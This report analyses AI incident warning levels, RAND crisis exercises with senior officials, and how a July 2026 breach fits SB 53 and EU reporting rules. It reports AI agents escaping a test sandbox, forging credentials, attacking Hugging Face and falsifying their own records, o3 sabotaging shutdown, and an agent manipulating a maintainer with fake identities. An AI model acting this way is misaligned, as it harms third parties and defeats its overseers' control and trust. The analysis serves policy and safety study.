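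The report's summary refers to five warning levels, and the institute repeated that number in August. There are six levels, numbered 0 to 5, so five is correct only if Level 0, normal operation, doesn't count as a warning. The table shortens the conditions for each level. "Production" here means real use rather than research or testing.

| Level | Name and colour | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline, white | No indications in research, testing or production |
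| 1 | Low, green | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Medium, yellow | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated and sporadic incidents in production |
| 3 | High, orange | Consistent patterns across several production incidents; two or more indicators in the same system or context; indications becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 | Severe, red | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
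| 5 | Emergency, black | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or a system successfully pursuing misaligned goals by itself, with cascading effects |

Level 0 was out of date when the report appeared, since the authors had collected laboratory evidence for all seven indicators. They also write that the indicators had appeared in production, which would rule out Level 1 and put the world at Level 2 or higher. However, they declined to take a position on the current level.

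The report also leaves unclear how many conditions an incident must meet, because it joins some with "and/or" and others only with semicolons. At Level 4, for example, "measurable harm" could be sufficient or just one of several requirements. If it is sufficient, one deceptive chatbot that costs one customer some money could raise the worldwide level to red. The table also can't work as an escalation rule because it neither assigns anyone to declare a level nor sets a deadline for acting afterwards.

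Nor do the levels match the legal definitions. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, tested whether AI models would let a computer shut down in the middle of a task. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 runs out of 100. The answer to whether this was a loss of control depends on the text:

| Text | How it applies to the shutdown tests |
|---|---|
| The institute's definition of loss of control | Not met, because the researchers could still stop the model |
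| The institute's warning levels | An indication at Level 1, since it occurred in a controlled experiment |
| SB 53's provision on loss of control | Not reportable, because nobody died or suffered an injury |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of September 2025 | Probably a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes subverting a shutdown mechanism |

An official who heard only that a company had "lost control" of a model would not know which of these meanings applied. The 2025 exercises could have explored this by giving participants several definitions and asking which ones fit the intelligence.

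### Rating the incidents of 2026

The institute did apply its levels to real incidents in August 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their permitted limits during tests and acted against real systems. It rated the incidents Level 2. But the indicators that it identified in each incident seem to fit different levels:

| Incident | Indicators identified by the institute | Level with matching wording |
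|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face | Unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation | 3, for two indicators in the same system |
| Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three organisations | Unauthorised acquisition of resources | 2, if the incidents count as isolated |
| An agent in a UK government test tried to insert malicious code into a public software project | Unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception, manipulation | 4, for three indicators in a single case |

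The Institute for Security and Technology justified Level 2 by saying that the incidents had moved from test environments into production and that they converged on the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources. The second reason uses the Level 2 meaning of convergence, in which several findings point to one indicator. At Level 4, convergence means that several indicators appear in one case. The British incident fits both meanings, and the table has no rule for choosing between them.

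A Level 2 rating can still be defended, but it would need further explanation even on a strict reading. All three incidents began in tests, and the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the third test, found no evidence of resulting harm. The British case doesn't reach Level 4 if that level requires widespread incidents and measurable harm as well as three indicators. But two indicators in the same system are a condition for Level 3, and the three incidents share a pattern across two companies.

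In the British case, the agent created fake identities to pressure the project's human maintainer, who noticed the attempt and refused the code. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged users' computers, there would have been measurable harm in addition to the three indicators, and Level 2 would be very hard to justify, even though the model would have behaved the same way up to that decision. The warning levels have no category for a near miss, although the outcome here seems to have depended partly on the maintainer's alertness.

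In this desk analysis, the institute tested a written threshold, which the 2025 exercises had not done. The analysis also gives better support to the institute's claim about monitoring, because it found that none of the three incidents had been monitored in real time. But like Gomez and colleagues, the institute applied its own scale, and it did not report whether other assessors would have agreed.

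### What developers have promised

AI developers have also promised to run their own emergency exercises. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for increasingly capable models, Anthropic committed to running exercises to ensure it was ready for certain incidents. Its examples were pausing training when a model reaches a capability threshold, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and dealing with severe jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a similar policy from December 2023, called for safety drills at least once a year.

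Both companies have since revised these policies, so the older wording may not reflect their current commitments. Neither pledge included publishing the results.

Anthropic's first example comes closest to testing a written threshold. The company could give its managers evaluation results just above and just below the level at which the policy requires a pause, and see whether their decision changes. That would test an internal escalation rule, but not whether anyone would report the matter to a government. OpenAI wanted its drills to test how well the organisation withstands the pressures of its own business and culture, but those pressures are mostly absent from a tabletop exercise.

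SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require them to rehearse the response, so a company can comply even if its staff have never tried the procedure. A company that does run an exercise could publish the decisions made and the clauses they were based on without revealing the security flaw in the scenario.

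## Crisis exercises with senior officials in Europe and the United States

A company's incident report achieves little until the government decides how to respond, and in a grave case ministers make that decision. RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises about such decisions. Its European branch held three with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, together with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had no clear triggers for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

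RAND had used the same format in the United States a year earlier, with a more violent scenario. Those participants had little doubt that they faced a crisis, but they didn't know who had caused it.

### The "Day After" format

Both sets of exercises follow RAND's "Day After" method, in which people are given a plausible crisis and reason through what it means and how to respond. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the American version in detail. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. In the first turn, an expert briefs them on the crisis and answers questions, and a facilitator leads a discussion of their aims and options. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse. The group hears another briefing, decides again, and then reviews its first decisions. Some groups also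 "backcast", or work out what somebody could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis.

The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that the world is otherwise much as it is today. They don't have to imitate real officials. Someone cast as Secretary of State, for example, represents the department's interests but not the current Secretary's personality or views.

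A notetaker records the issues on which the group's decisions depended, the capabilities it wished it had, and the "playbooks" (ready-made plans) it wanted. The notes include wishes that participants only implied. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs. For some later games, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, notetakers filled in a standard template and an internal AI tool combined the results, which were then reviewed for accuracy and completeness.

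Notes of this kind are useful for finding gaps but less useful for showing that an existing plan worked, since a group that coped well would leave two of the three headings almost empty. Deciding what a discussion "implied" also takes judgement. Two notetakers could code the same session separately and compare their lists to see how much the findings depend on the observer.

### When does cybercrime become a national crisis?

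In each European session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. The scenario centred on FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had the government's public backing and money. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. It was "open-weight", meaning anyone could download it and run a private copy, so the government lost its influence over FlowGPT's developer.

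The officials had to decide when the pace and scale of the attacks amounted to a national crisis rather than a routine problem. This is difficult with cybercrime because it happens every day, and no single attack marks the change. The police deal with criminals who lock one company's files, but the cabinet may need to meet if this happens to hundreds of companies a week.

Participants named clear escalation thresholds, agreed in advance, as one of their priorities. RAND's summary combines the findings from the three countries and gives no threshold in attacks, victims or euros. Using such a threshold would require somebody to know the number of attacks or victims, or the amount in euros. The table applies four possible triggers, invented for illustration, to the two turns.

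| Possible trigger | Who would have the figure | FlowGPT | The open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts using the model for attacks | The developer | Available if the developer looks and tells the government | Unavailable once criminals run their own copies |
| Score on a test of hacking ability | Whoever can test the model | Depends on the developer's cooperation | Available to any competent laboratory |
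| Hospitals or power companies out of service | The operators and the national cyber agency | Available quickly, but may not show which model was involved | The same |
| Money lost to cybercrime | Victims, insurers and police | Available weeks later | The same |

The number of hospitals out of service is probably the best trigger for convening ministers, since it is available quickly and doesn't depend on the developer. But it wouldn't show whether restricting FlowGPT would help. To judge that, ministers would need to know how much the model adds to what criminals can already do, and hardly anyone collects this information. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that the most important gap is in evidence of actual misuse, because most work over the past three years has gone into assessing what models can do. It also suggests treating attackers' use of AI as a baseline assumption. If nearly all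 attackers use AI, a threshold based on the number of "AI-enabled attacks" will soon cover nearly all attacks.

The exercises also began after one important escalation, the decision that the matter was serious enough for cabinet ministers. In practice, the person making that decision might be a duty officer at a cyber agency on a Sunday, with a dozen reports that may or may not be connected. An agreed threshold for escalation would be most useful to that officer, so a test of one should include people who do that job.

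Participants also found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so the agencies could not decide what to protect first. Participants proposed measures including restricting access to the model and simulating attacks on critical systems. They thought specific advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad public warnings or silence. They discussed whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries, and found international negotiations too slow for the crisis.

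### A clear threshold with the developer's numbers

The officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks independently, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Even a precise threshold could fail under these conditions. Suppose a government has agreed that 500 attacks a week through one model is a national crisis. Criminals carry out 1,000, but the developer's monitoring recognises only 40% of them, so the developer honestly reports 400 and the threshold isn't met. A less honest developer could get the same result by counting only attacks that succeeded. The precise number may even do harm, because it gives officials a reason to wait when a vague rule would have let them act on a suspicion.

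The government in the scenario had reasons to accept a low figure. It had funded FlowGPT's developer, and acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic consequences of opposing a strategic asset. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain more information. This might work with FlowGPT's developer if the government attached the conditions before it paid, but it wouldn't work with a foreign company that has released an open-weight model and has no contract to lose.

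Developers can also have reasons to exaggerate. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* describes an exercise in which an American company asks for direct government support after its system passes a performance threshold that the company says represents artificial general intelligence (AGI). A government that can't check this claim may spend a great deal of money because of it.

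Independent testing would remove part of the problem. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published its own test results within six days (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). The EU had legal authority but no equivalent body, according to CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*. It has since started to build one. The European Commission expects to be able to evaluate models' cybersecurity risks in 2027, according to the Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. The Commission's AI Office has also set up a consortium to develop the tests and carry out assessments on demand (ITPro, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*).

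Testing a model shows what it can do, but the officials also needed to know what criminals were doing with it. When a model runs on its developer's servers, much of that evidence is in the developer's logs. Officials would still depend on the developer under reporting rules, because a company with poor monitoring may never become aware of anything to report.

RAND had identified both gaps before the European exercises. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and that detection relied on developers, with little independent validation. Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria co-wrote both that report and the account of the European exercises. The officials' confusion therefore did not surprise the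 researchers, who had chosen a scenario likely to expose it. It is very hard to set a threshold for gradually rising crime, so the scenario is a fair test of whether a rule is needed but weak evidence of how often officials would be confused in other kinds of crises.

### An attack with no known attacker

The American exercise, Robot Insurgency, took place four times over two months starting in spring 2025, each time with different people. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the president, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

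In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks, killing 26 people in Los Angeles and causing disruption across the country. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and the government couldn't tell who was responsible. A week later in the story, the committee learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through the world's digital systems and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

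RAND's observers identified seven issues that were central to the discussions. Whether the attack was a national crisis was not one of them, apparently because 26 sudden deaths had made the answer clear. This suggests that governments most need an agreed threshold for harm that builds up slowly.

The most important question was who had carried out the attack. If it came from China, participants said, it was an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, the two countries would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading, which would be difficult if the United States was already mobilising against China.

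Participants called measures that made sense whoever was to blame "no-regret" responses. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

Once participants in all four runs knew that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups also said that cooperation with China was vital and wanted a private channel for it to be set up before any such crisis. The two groups that discussed public messaging couldn't agree on what civilians should do. Some participants thought civilians could destroy potentially dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed to end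 the crisis.

The new evidence clearly mattered to the participants, but the exercise can't show how much it changed their decisions. The second turn revealed the attacker and also made the attack far worse, so either change could have led participants to want electromagnetic weapons. Smith and colleagues don't count how many people changed their recommendation. The best evidence for the effect of attribution comes from the first turn, when participants explained what they would do under each theory. A cleaner design would use structured variants, in which the organisers give two groups the same attack with the same 26 deaths, but tell one that China was responsible and the other that an AI agent was.

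The exercise also qualifies the European finding that time spent debating the nature of a crisis is time lost. A committee that skipped the debate in Los Angeles might have moved forces towards Taiwan just when it needed China's help. An escalation rule can allow for this by letting deaths and disruption alone trigger a meeting of ministers and the no-regret measures, while requiring evidence about the cause before any retaliation. The test that Gomez and colleagues propose reverses this order, since its first step is to determine whether AI was a causal factor. That suits a rule that applies only to AI incidents, but a government would also need a broader emergency rule.

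A reporting law might also have given the committee the fact it lacked. Because 26 people had died, SB 53 would require a developer that had lost control of a frontier model to report it, but the developer would first have to recognise that its model was involved in the attack. Nobody in the exercise played a developer, so the participants did not learn whether such a report would have reached them that week.

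### What a few groups of officials can show

The Robot Insurgency exercises had 50 participants: 17 current or former US government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth run. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how officials would behave than the setting suggests. The European exercises had between 45 and 60 participants in total, all senior officials, although few of them are likely to have sat in a real cabinet.

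People in a discussion influence each other, so for statistical purposes each session is closer to one observation than to 20. Even if RAND had drawn the three European groups at random and all three had got stuck on the crisis threshold, the result would be compatible with only about 37% of such groups getting stuck, because at that rate all three would do so about 5% of the time. In practice, organisers invite participants rather than drawing them at random. For the American exercises, RAND looked for officials whose work involved AI policy or who had shown an interest in it, so a real committee might know less and be more confused.

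Neither set of exercises can produce an error rate, because the scenarios had no correct answers to score responses against. They aren't forecasts either. The scenario's writers chose to have AI agents attack Los Angeles, and the 26 deaths are not an estimate of how many people such an attack would kill.

Smith and colleagues call their results an initial view. They changed the scenario and the suggested courses of action slightly between runs, and they note that RAND's own observers picked out the key issues. They plan to judge which policies are best only after they have done enough runs.

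RAND has since run many more games, and its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total in the hundreds. Similar difficulties have come up in other scenarios. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus, and the thresholds for escalation and deterrence were again a key issue. In seven games about a Chinese influence campaign, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players struggled to identify who was responsible and choose a response in time.

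This repetition makes it less likely that one odd scenario caused the confusion, but it is not independent confirmation, because the same organisation ran the games in much the same format. Adding up the games in RAND's reports could also count some of them twice. The report on economic and societal impacts and *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* each cover 26 games, and both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, played over overlapping periods.

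Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are connected. They expect governments to make much of their AGI policy in response to crises, so it helps to find out beforehand what officials will ask for. One example is the conflict between the possible responses to China. An analyst could have listed "attribution" as a problem without noticing that the best response to one attacker would ruin the response to another. The short sessions are also easier for senior people to attend, and one group is enough to show that a government has no agreed threshold. A phone call to the right ministry might show that too, but the exercise also shows what ministers do without a threshold.

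Organisers would have to compare groups to learn whether a threshold helps. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames of this sort as evidence about behaviour. One example is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which used a fictional crisis between the United States and China to compare the decisions of 107 national security experts with those of simulated players run by language models. RAND could give half of its European groups a written crisis threshold and record when each group first orders a measure. If the groups with a threshold spend just as long arguing about whether the attacks meet it, the threshold has changed what they debate without shortening the debate. RAND already plans similar variations of Robot Insurgency, in which participants can identify the attacker quickly or have a prepared playbook to criticise.

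Large cyber exercises come closer to a test because they start from a written plan or have a visible result. About 5,000 experts took part in Cyber Europe in June 2026, the first EU-wide test of a 2025 framework that sets out who does what in a cyber crisis, according to The Brussels Times' *Rail and port attacks drive EU’s first cyber defence test* (2026). In NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise, some 1,800 people spent seven days defending simulated national systems from a team of hackers, while a map showed which countries had lost their virtual power grids. One of the two Irish teams lost its grid for 10 or 15 minutes, according to a member of Ireland's cyber command quoted in The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). The reporter found AI "oddly peripheral" to the exercise. Organisers could have AI agents carry out some of the attacks, without telling the defenders which ones, and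 measure how long it takes anyone to notice.

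## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach traced through the reporting rules

RAND's officials argued about invented attacks, but a real one occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have published enough dates to trace the breach through SB 53 and the European rules step by step. The walkthrough below is an illustration, not a legal finding, because some facts are still private and regulators have said very little about how they interpret the rules.

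### Who knew what

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The research model did most of the damage. The two main accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

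| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in research runs reached the internet | One team had seen forbidden internet access and agents leaving messages for each other | Nothing on record |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and advised that it need not stop | Nothing on record |
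| 4–5 July | An internal server failed late on 4 July after agents had taken it over | On 5 July, responders found an administrator-level break-in and took the server offline | Nothing on record |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing about the attack | An intruder was in its systems, and it cut off access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | What Hugging Face had published | An autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose |
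| 19 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led back to ExploitGym, but not to Hugging Face | No change |
| 20 July | The companies compared stolen credentials | Its agents were probably responsible | The same |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | No change | No change |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published their reports | Agents had also falsified parts of their own records | The same, from the reports |

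For four days after 16 July, each company knew only part of what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had identified an autonomous system but not the model behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only to ask, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

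Knowledge was also divided inside OpenAI. The responders who investigated the 27 June alert learned that agents were using a server as a message board, but OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not see the significance of this in early July. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

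Almost everything in the table's third column comes from OpenAI. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, so they did not check what its staff knew or how they responded. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser.

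### The forms of SB 53 that require harm

SB 53 defines four forms of critical safety incident, and the breach does not meet the definition of three of them on any date in the table. OpenAI has not reported that anybody took model weights, and no injury has come to light, which rules out the forms on stolen weights and loss of control. The form on catastrophic risk does not make clear how much harm must result. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read it as requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even if a smaller harm were enough, the theft of credentials and private source code from a model-sharing platform hardly shows that a risk on that scale has materialised.

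The remaining form, in which a model deceives its developer, is the only one that could plausibly have applied, and it is easy to overlook. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for a legislative hearing on 10 August, leaves it out and describes SB 53 as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier Assembly analysis of the bill had listed all four forms.

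The result would have been the same under New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Arnold and Llerena point out that these laws define a critical safety incident in identical words.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The breach fits the deception form only if it involved deception used to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and there was a demonstrated material increase in catastrophic risk.

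When Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The August reports make deception much more likely. METR found that agents had extensively researched how to falsify their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, some recorded commands differed from those the agent had actually run. METR adds that all the falsification it saw was small in scale. It also had to rely on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", for much of the reading.

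In another candidate from OpenAI's report, agents forged administrator credentials and an OpenAI server accepted them. This is a fairly plain case of deceiving a control. A lawyer for the company could answer that the agents deceived a machine, and that getting past a technical control is different from lying to the people who own it.

It is unclear whom the falsified records were meant to deceive. The agents expected an automated scorer to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check. OpenAI says the attempts did not alter the logs that its graders and monitors see, and it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. If "monitoring" in SB 53 means watching for danger, deceiving a scorer may not count. But the law refers to deception used "to subvert" controls or monitoring. That wording describes an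 aim, which an attempt can have even if it fails or the check doesn't exist. Whether an AI agent has aims in the legal sense is also disputed, and Arnold and Llerena warn that deception is hard to define if it depends on a model's intentions.

### The exclusion for evaluations

SB 53 only excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour in question is deceiving the developer. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because the test was not designed for an attack on a real company.

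The likely purpose of the exclusion supports the same conclusion. A developer that sets a trap to see whether its model will lie expects some lies, and without the exclusion it would have to consider reporting every test that produced one. OpenAI had not set a trap of this kind.

If a court nevertheless excluded every kind of evaluation, the agents' departure from this one would help the case, but less than one might expect. Outside the test they broke into Hugging Face, which is not their developer, so that attack did not deceive OpenAI. They did try to deceive OpenAI's scorer by falsifying their records, but they did so inside the test runs.

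The use of forged credentials is harder to classify. Agents used them on an OpenAI server that supported the tests but was not one of their assigned targets. This was "outside the context" of the evaluation if "context" means the place where an act happens. If it means the reason the model is running, the agents were still inside it, because everything they did was an attempt to get a passing score.

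Some of the earlier events happened in training runs in May, so an exclusion for evaluations could not cover them. But the agents in those runs mostly left notes on a shared server and looked for missing files. Although these actions were unauthorised, it would be hard to call them deceptive.

### Did the breach demonstrate a catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to increase the risk of catastrophe.

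However, the condition concerns what an event demonstrates, which can go far beyond the damage it does. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and "a critical shift in the security landscape". SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, so OpenAI's description supports part of the case for reporting.

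OpenAI also has contrary evidence from later experiments, in which the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. This suggests that much of the danger came from the test configuration, although OpenAI will need to repeat such tests on stronger models. SB 53 does not specify a baseline for measuring an increase in risk, so neither side can use a number to settle whether risk increased.

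Based on the facts published by the end of August, the breach probably meets the conditions on deception and evaluations, but it is unclear whether it meets the one on catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer might have filed a report anyway, since the form requires little more than a date, a short description and a reason.

### The European triggers

Article 73 of the AI Act did not apply, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems and no system had that status in July 2026. The only European duty that could have applied was in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk and was already in force for newer models.

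The research model may fall outside the Act, which excludes models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the model, for internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol is much harder to exclude, because OpenAI was selling it. One agent running on it executed code on a Hugging Face production server, and others copied small amounts of protected data. A European report might therefore have had to be based on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it played the smaller part in the breach.

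It is also uncertain whether the breach was a "serious incident" under the Act's definition. Nobody died or fell ill, and Hugging Face suffered no serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The public facts don't establish that the intrusion seriously harmed property or breached data-protection duties, though someone could argue either.

The Code of Practice is clearer for companies that have signed it. Its five-day category covers serious cybersecurity breaches and doesn't require an injury. Most security engineers would call this breach serious, because the agents gained the equivalent of administrator access to one of Hugging Face's computing clusters and took credentials for its production systems.

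### When the deadline would have started

SB 53's 15 days run from discovery, and the Code's five run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The table shows the deadlines for several possible starting dates, assuming that what OpenAI knew on each date was reportable.

| Starting date | What OpenAI had learned | SB 53, 15 days | Code of Practice, five days |
|---|---|---|---|
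| About 26 May | Agents had reached the internet | 10 June | 31 May |
| 27 June | Agents were coordinating and scanning its network | 12 July | 2 July |
| 5 July | Somebody had taken over an internal server | 20 July | 10 July |
| 20 July | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 4 August | 25 July |

The deadlines most naturally run from 20 July, and OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came well before either one. But the administrator-level break-in that responders found on 5 July was arguably a serious cybersecurity breach itself. If so, a first report was due in Brussels on 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Warning a regulator one day ahead would probably not have prevented the attack, but it might have made OpenAI's leaders ask why a test that had just taken over a server was running again.

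The evidence of deception came late. METR's team first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, and its findings about falsified records became public on 26 August. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it had to decide by 4 August whether the deception form applied, possibly before it knew how much its agents had falsified. SB 53 does not specify whether the 15 days start when the company discovers the event or when it discovers the fact that makes the event reportable. It also does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, which matters when one team saw something in May that the leaders still didn't understand in July.

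### Three variants

Each variant below changes one fact. The European column assumes that the developer has signed the Code of Practice.

| Fact changed | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Disputed, and only under the deception form | Probably reportable within five days |
| The attack injures one person | Reportable if OpenAI had lost control and this caused the injury | Probably reportable within five days |
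| The target is a hospital, and nobody is hurt | Still disputed, but catastrophic risk is easier to argue | Within two days if the disruption is serious and irreversible, otherwise probably five |
| OpenAI never identifies its own agents | No deadline starts | No deadline starts |

Suppose the intrusion disabled a model that a clinic was running on Hugging Face and a patient suffered a minor injury. SB 53's loss-of-control category doesn't require a serious injury, so this one could make an otherwise unreportable incident reportable. The parties could still argue about whether OpenAI lost control. Control could mean being able to stop the agents or knowing what they are doing, and OpenAI would be the first to choose between these meanings. It may never have lost the ability to stop them, since its responders shut the tests down within about a day of the 19 July alert, but by 8 July it no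 longer knew what they were doing.

If the target had been a hospital and nobody was hurt, the Californian forms that require injury would still not apply. The change would affect only the condition on catastrophic risk, because mass injuries are easier to foresee when agents have administrator access to a hospital's systems. If the agents were still inside the target's systems when OpenAI found out, the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger could apply, but only if the incident already qualified under the deception form.

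Europe's two-day category requires irreversible disruption, so a hospital that restores its systems from a backup after a week of severe disruption might not qualify, even though the category seems suited to hospitals. A hospital might also take longer than Hugging Face to notice the intruder. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that Hugging Face may have detected the attack more easily because it is an AI company that uses AI in its defences.

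The last variant came close to happening. The alert on 19 July concerned a different attack, by agents on OpenAI's own systems, that played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might not have searched the files where it found the credentials. Hugging Face had the server name in its evidence and might have traced the attack eventually, but nothing required OpenAI to search those files.

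SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. Hugging Face could have tried to file a report on 16 July, but it would have had to explain why the attack qualified. Hugging Face didn't know who had developed the model, so it could hardly show that the model had deceived its developer.

### What the authorities heard

No public record shows that OpenAI filed a report with California's Office of Emergency Services or with the EU's AI Office. California law keeps such reports out of public records, so OpenAI could have filed one there without it becoming public. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but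 the spokesperson did not name them.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, gave the clearest official reading of SB 53 at the hearing on 10 August. He said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The site didn't report his reasons, so it isn't clear which condition he thought the breach failed to meet. He also spoke 16 days before METR published its findings on falsified records. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

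California has a second reporting channel. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, Cal OES invites developers to confidentially submit periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The breach came from internal use, so OpenAI could have described it in a summary even if it was not a critical safety incident. Whether it did so is confidential, and a periodic summary would arrive too late to help in an emergency.

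Other officials used their ordinary powers. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that by early August a US House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

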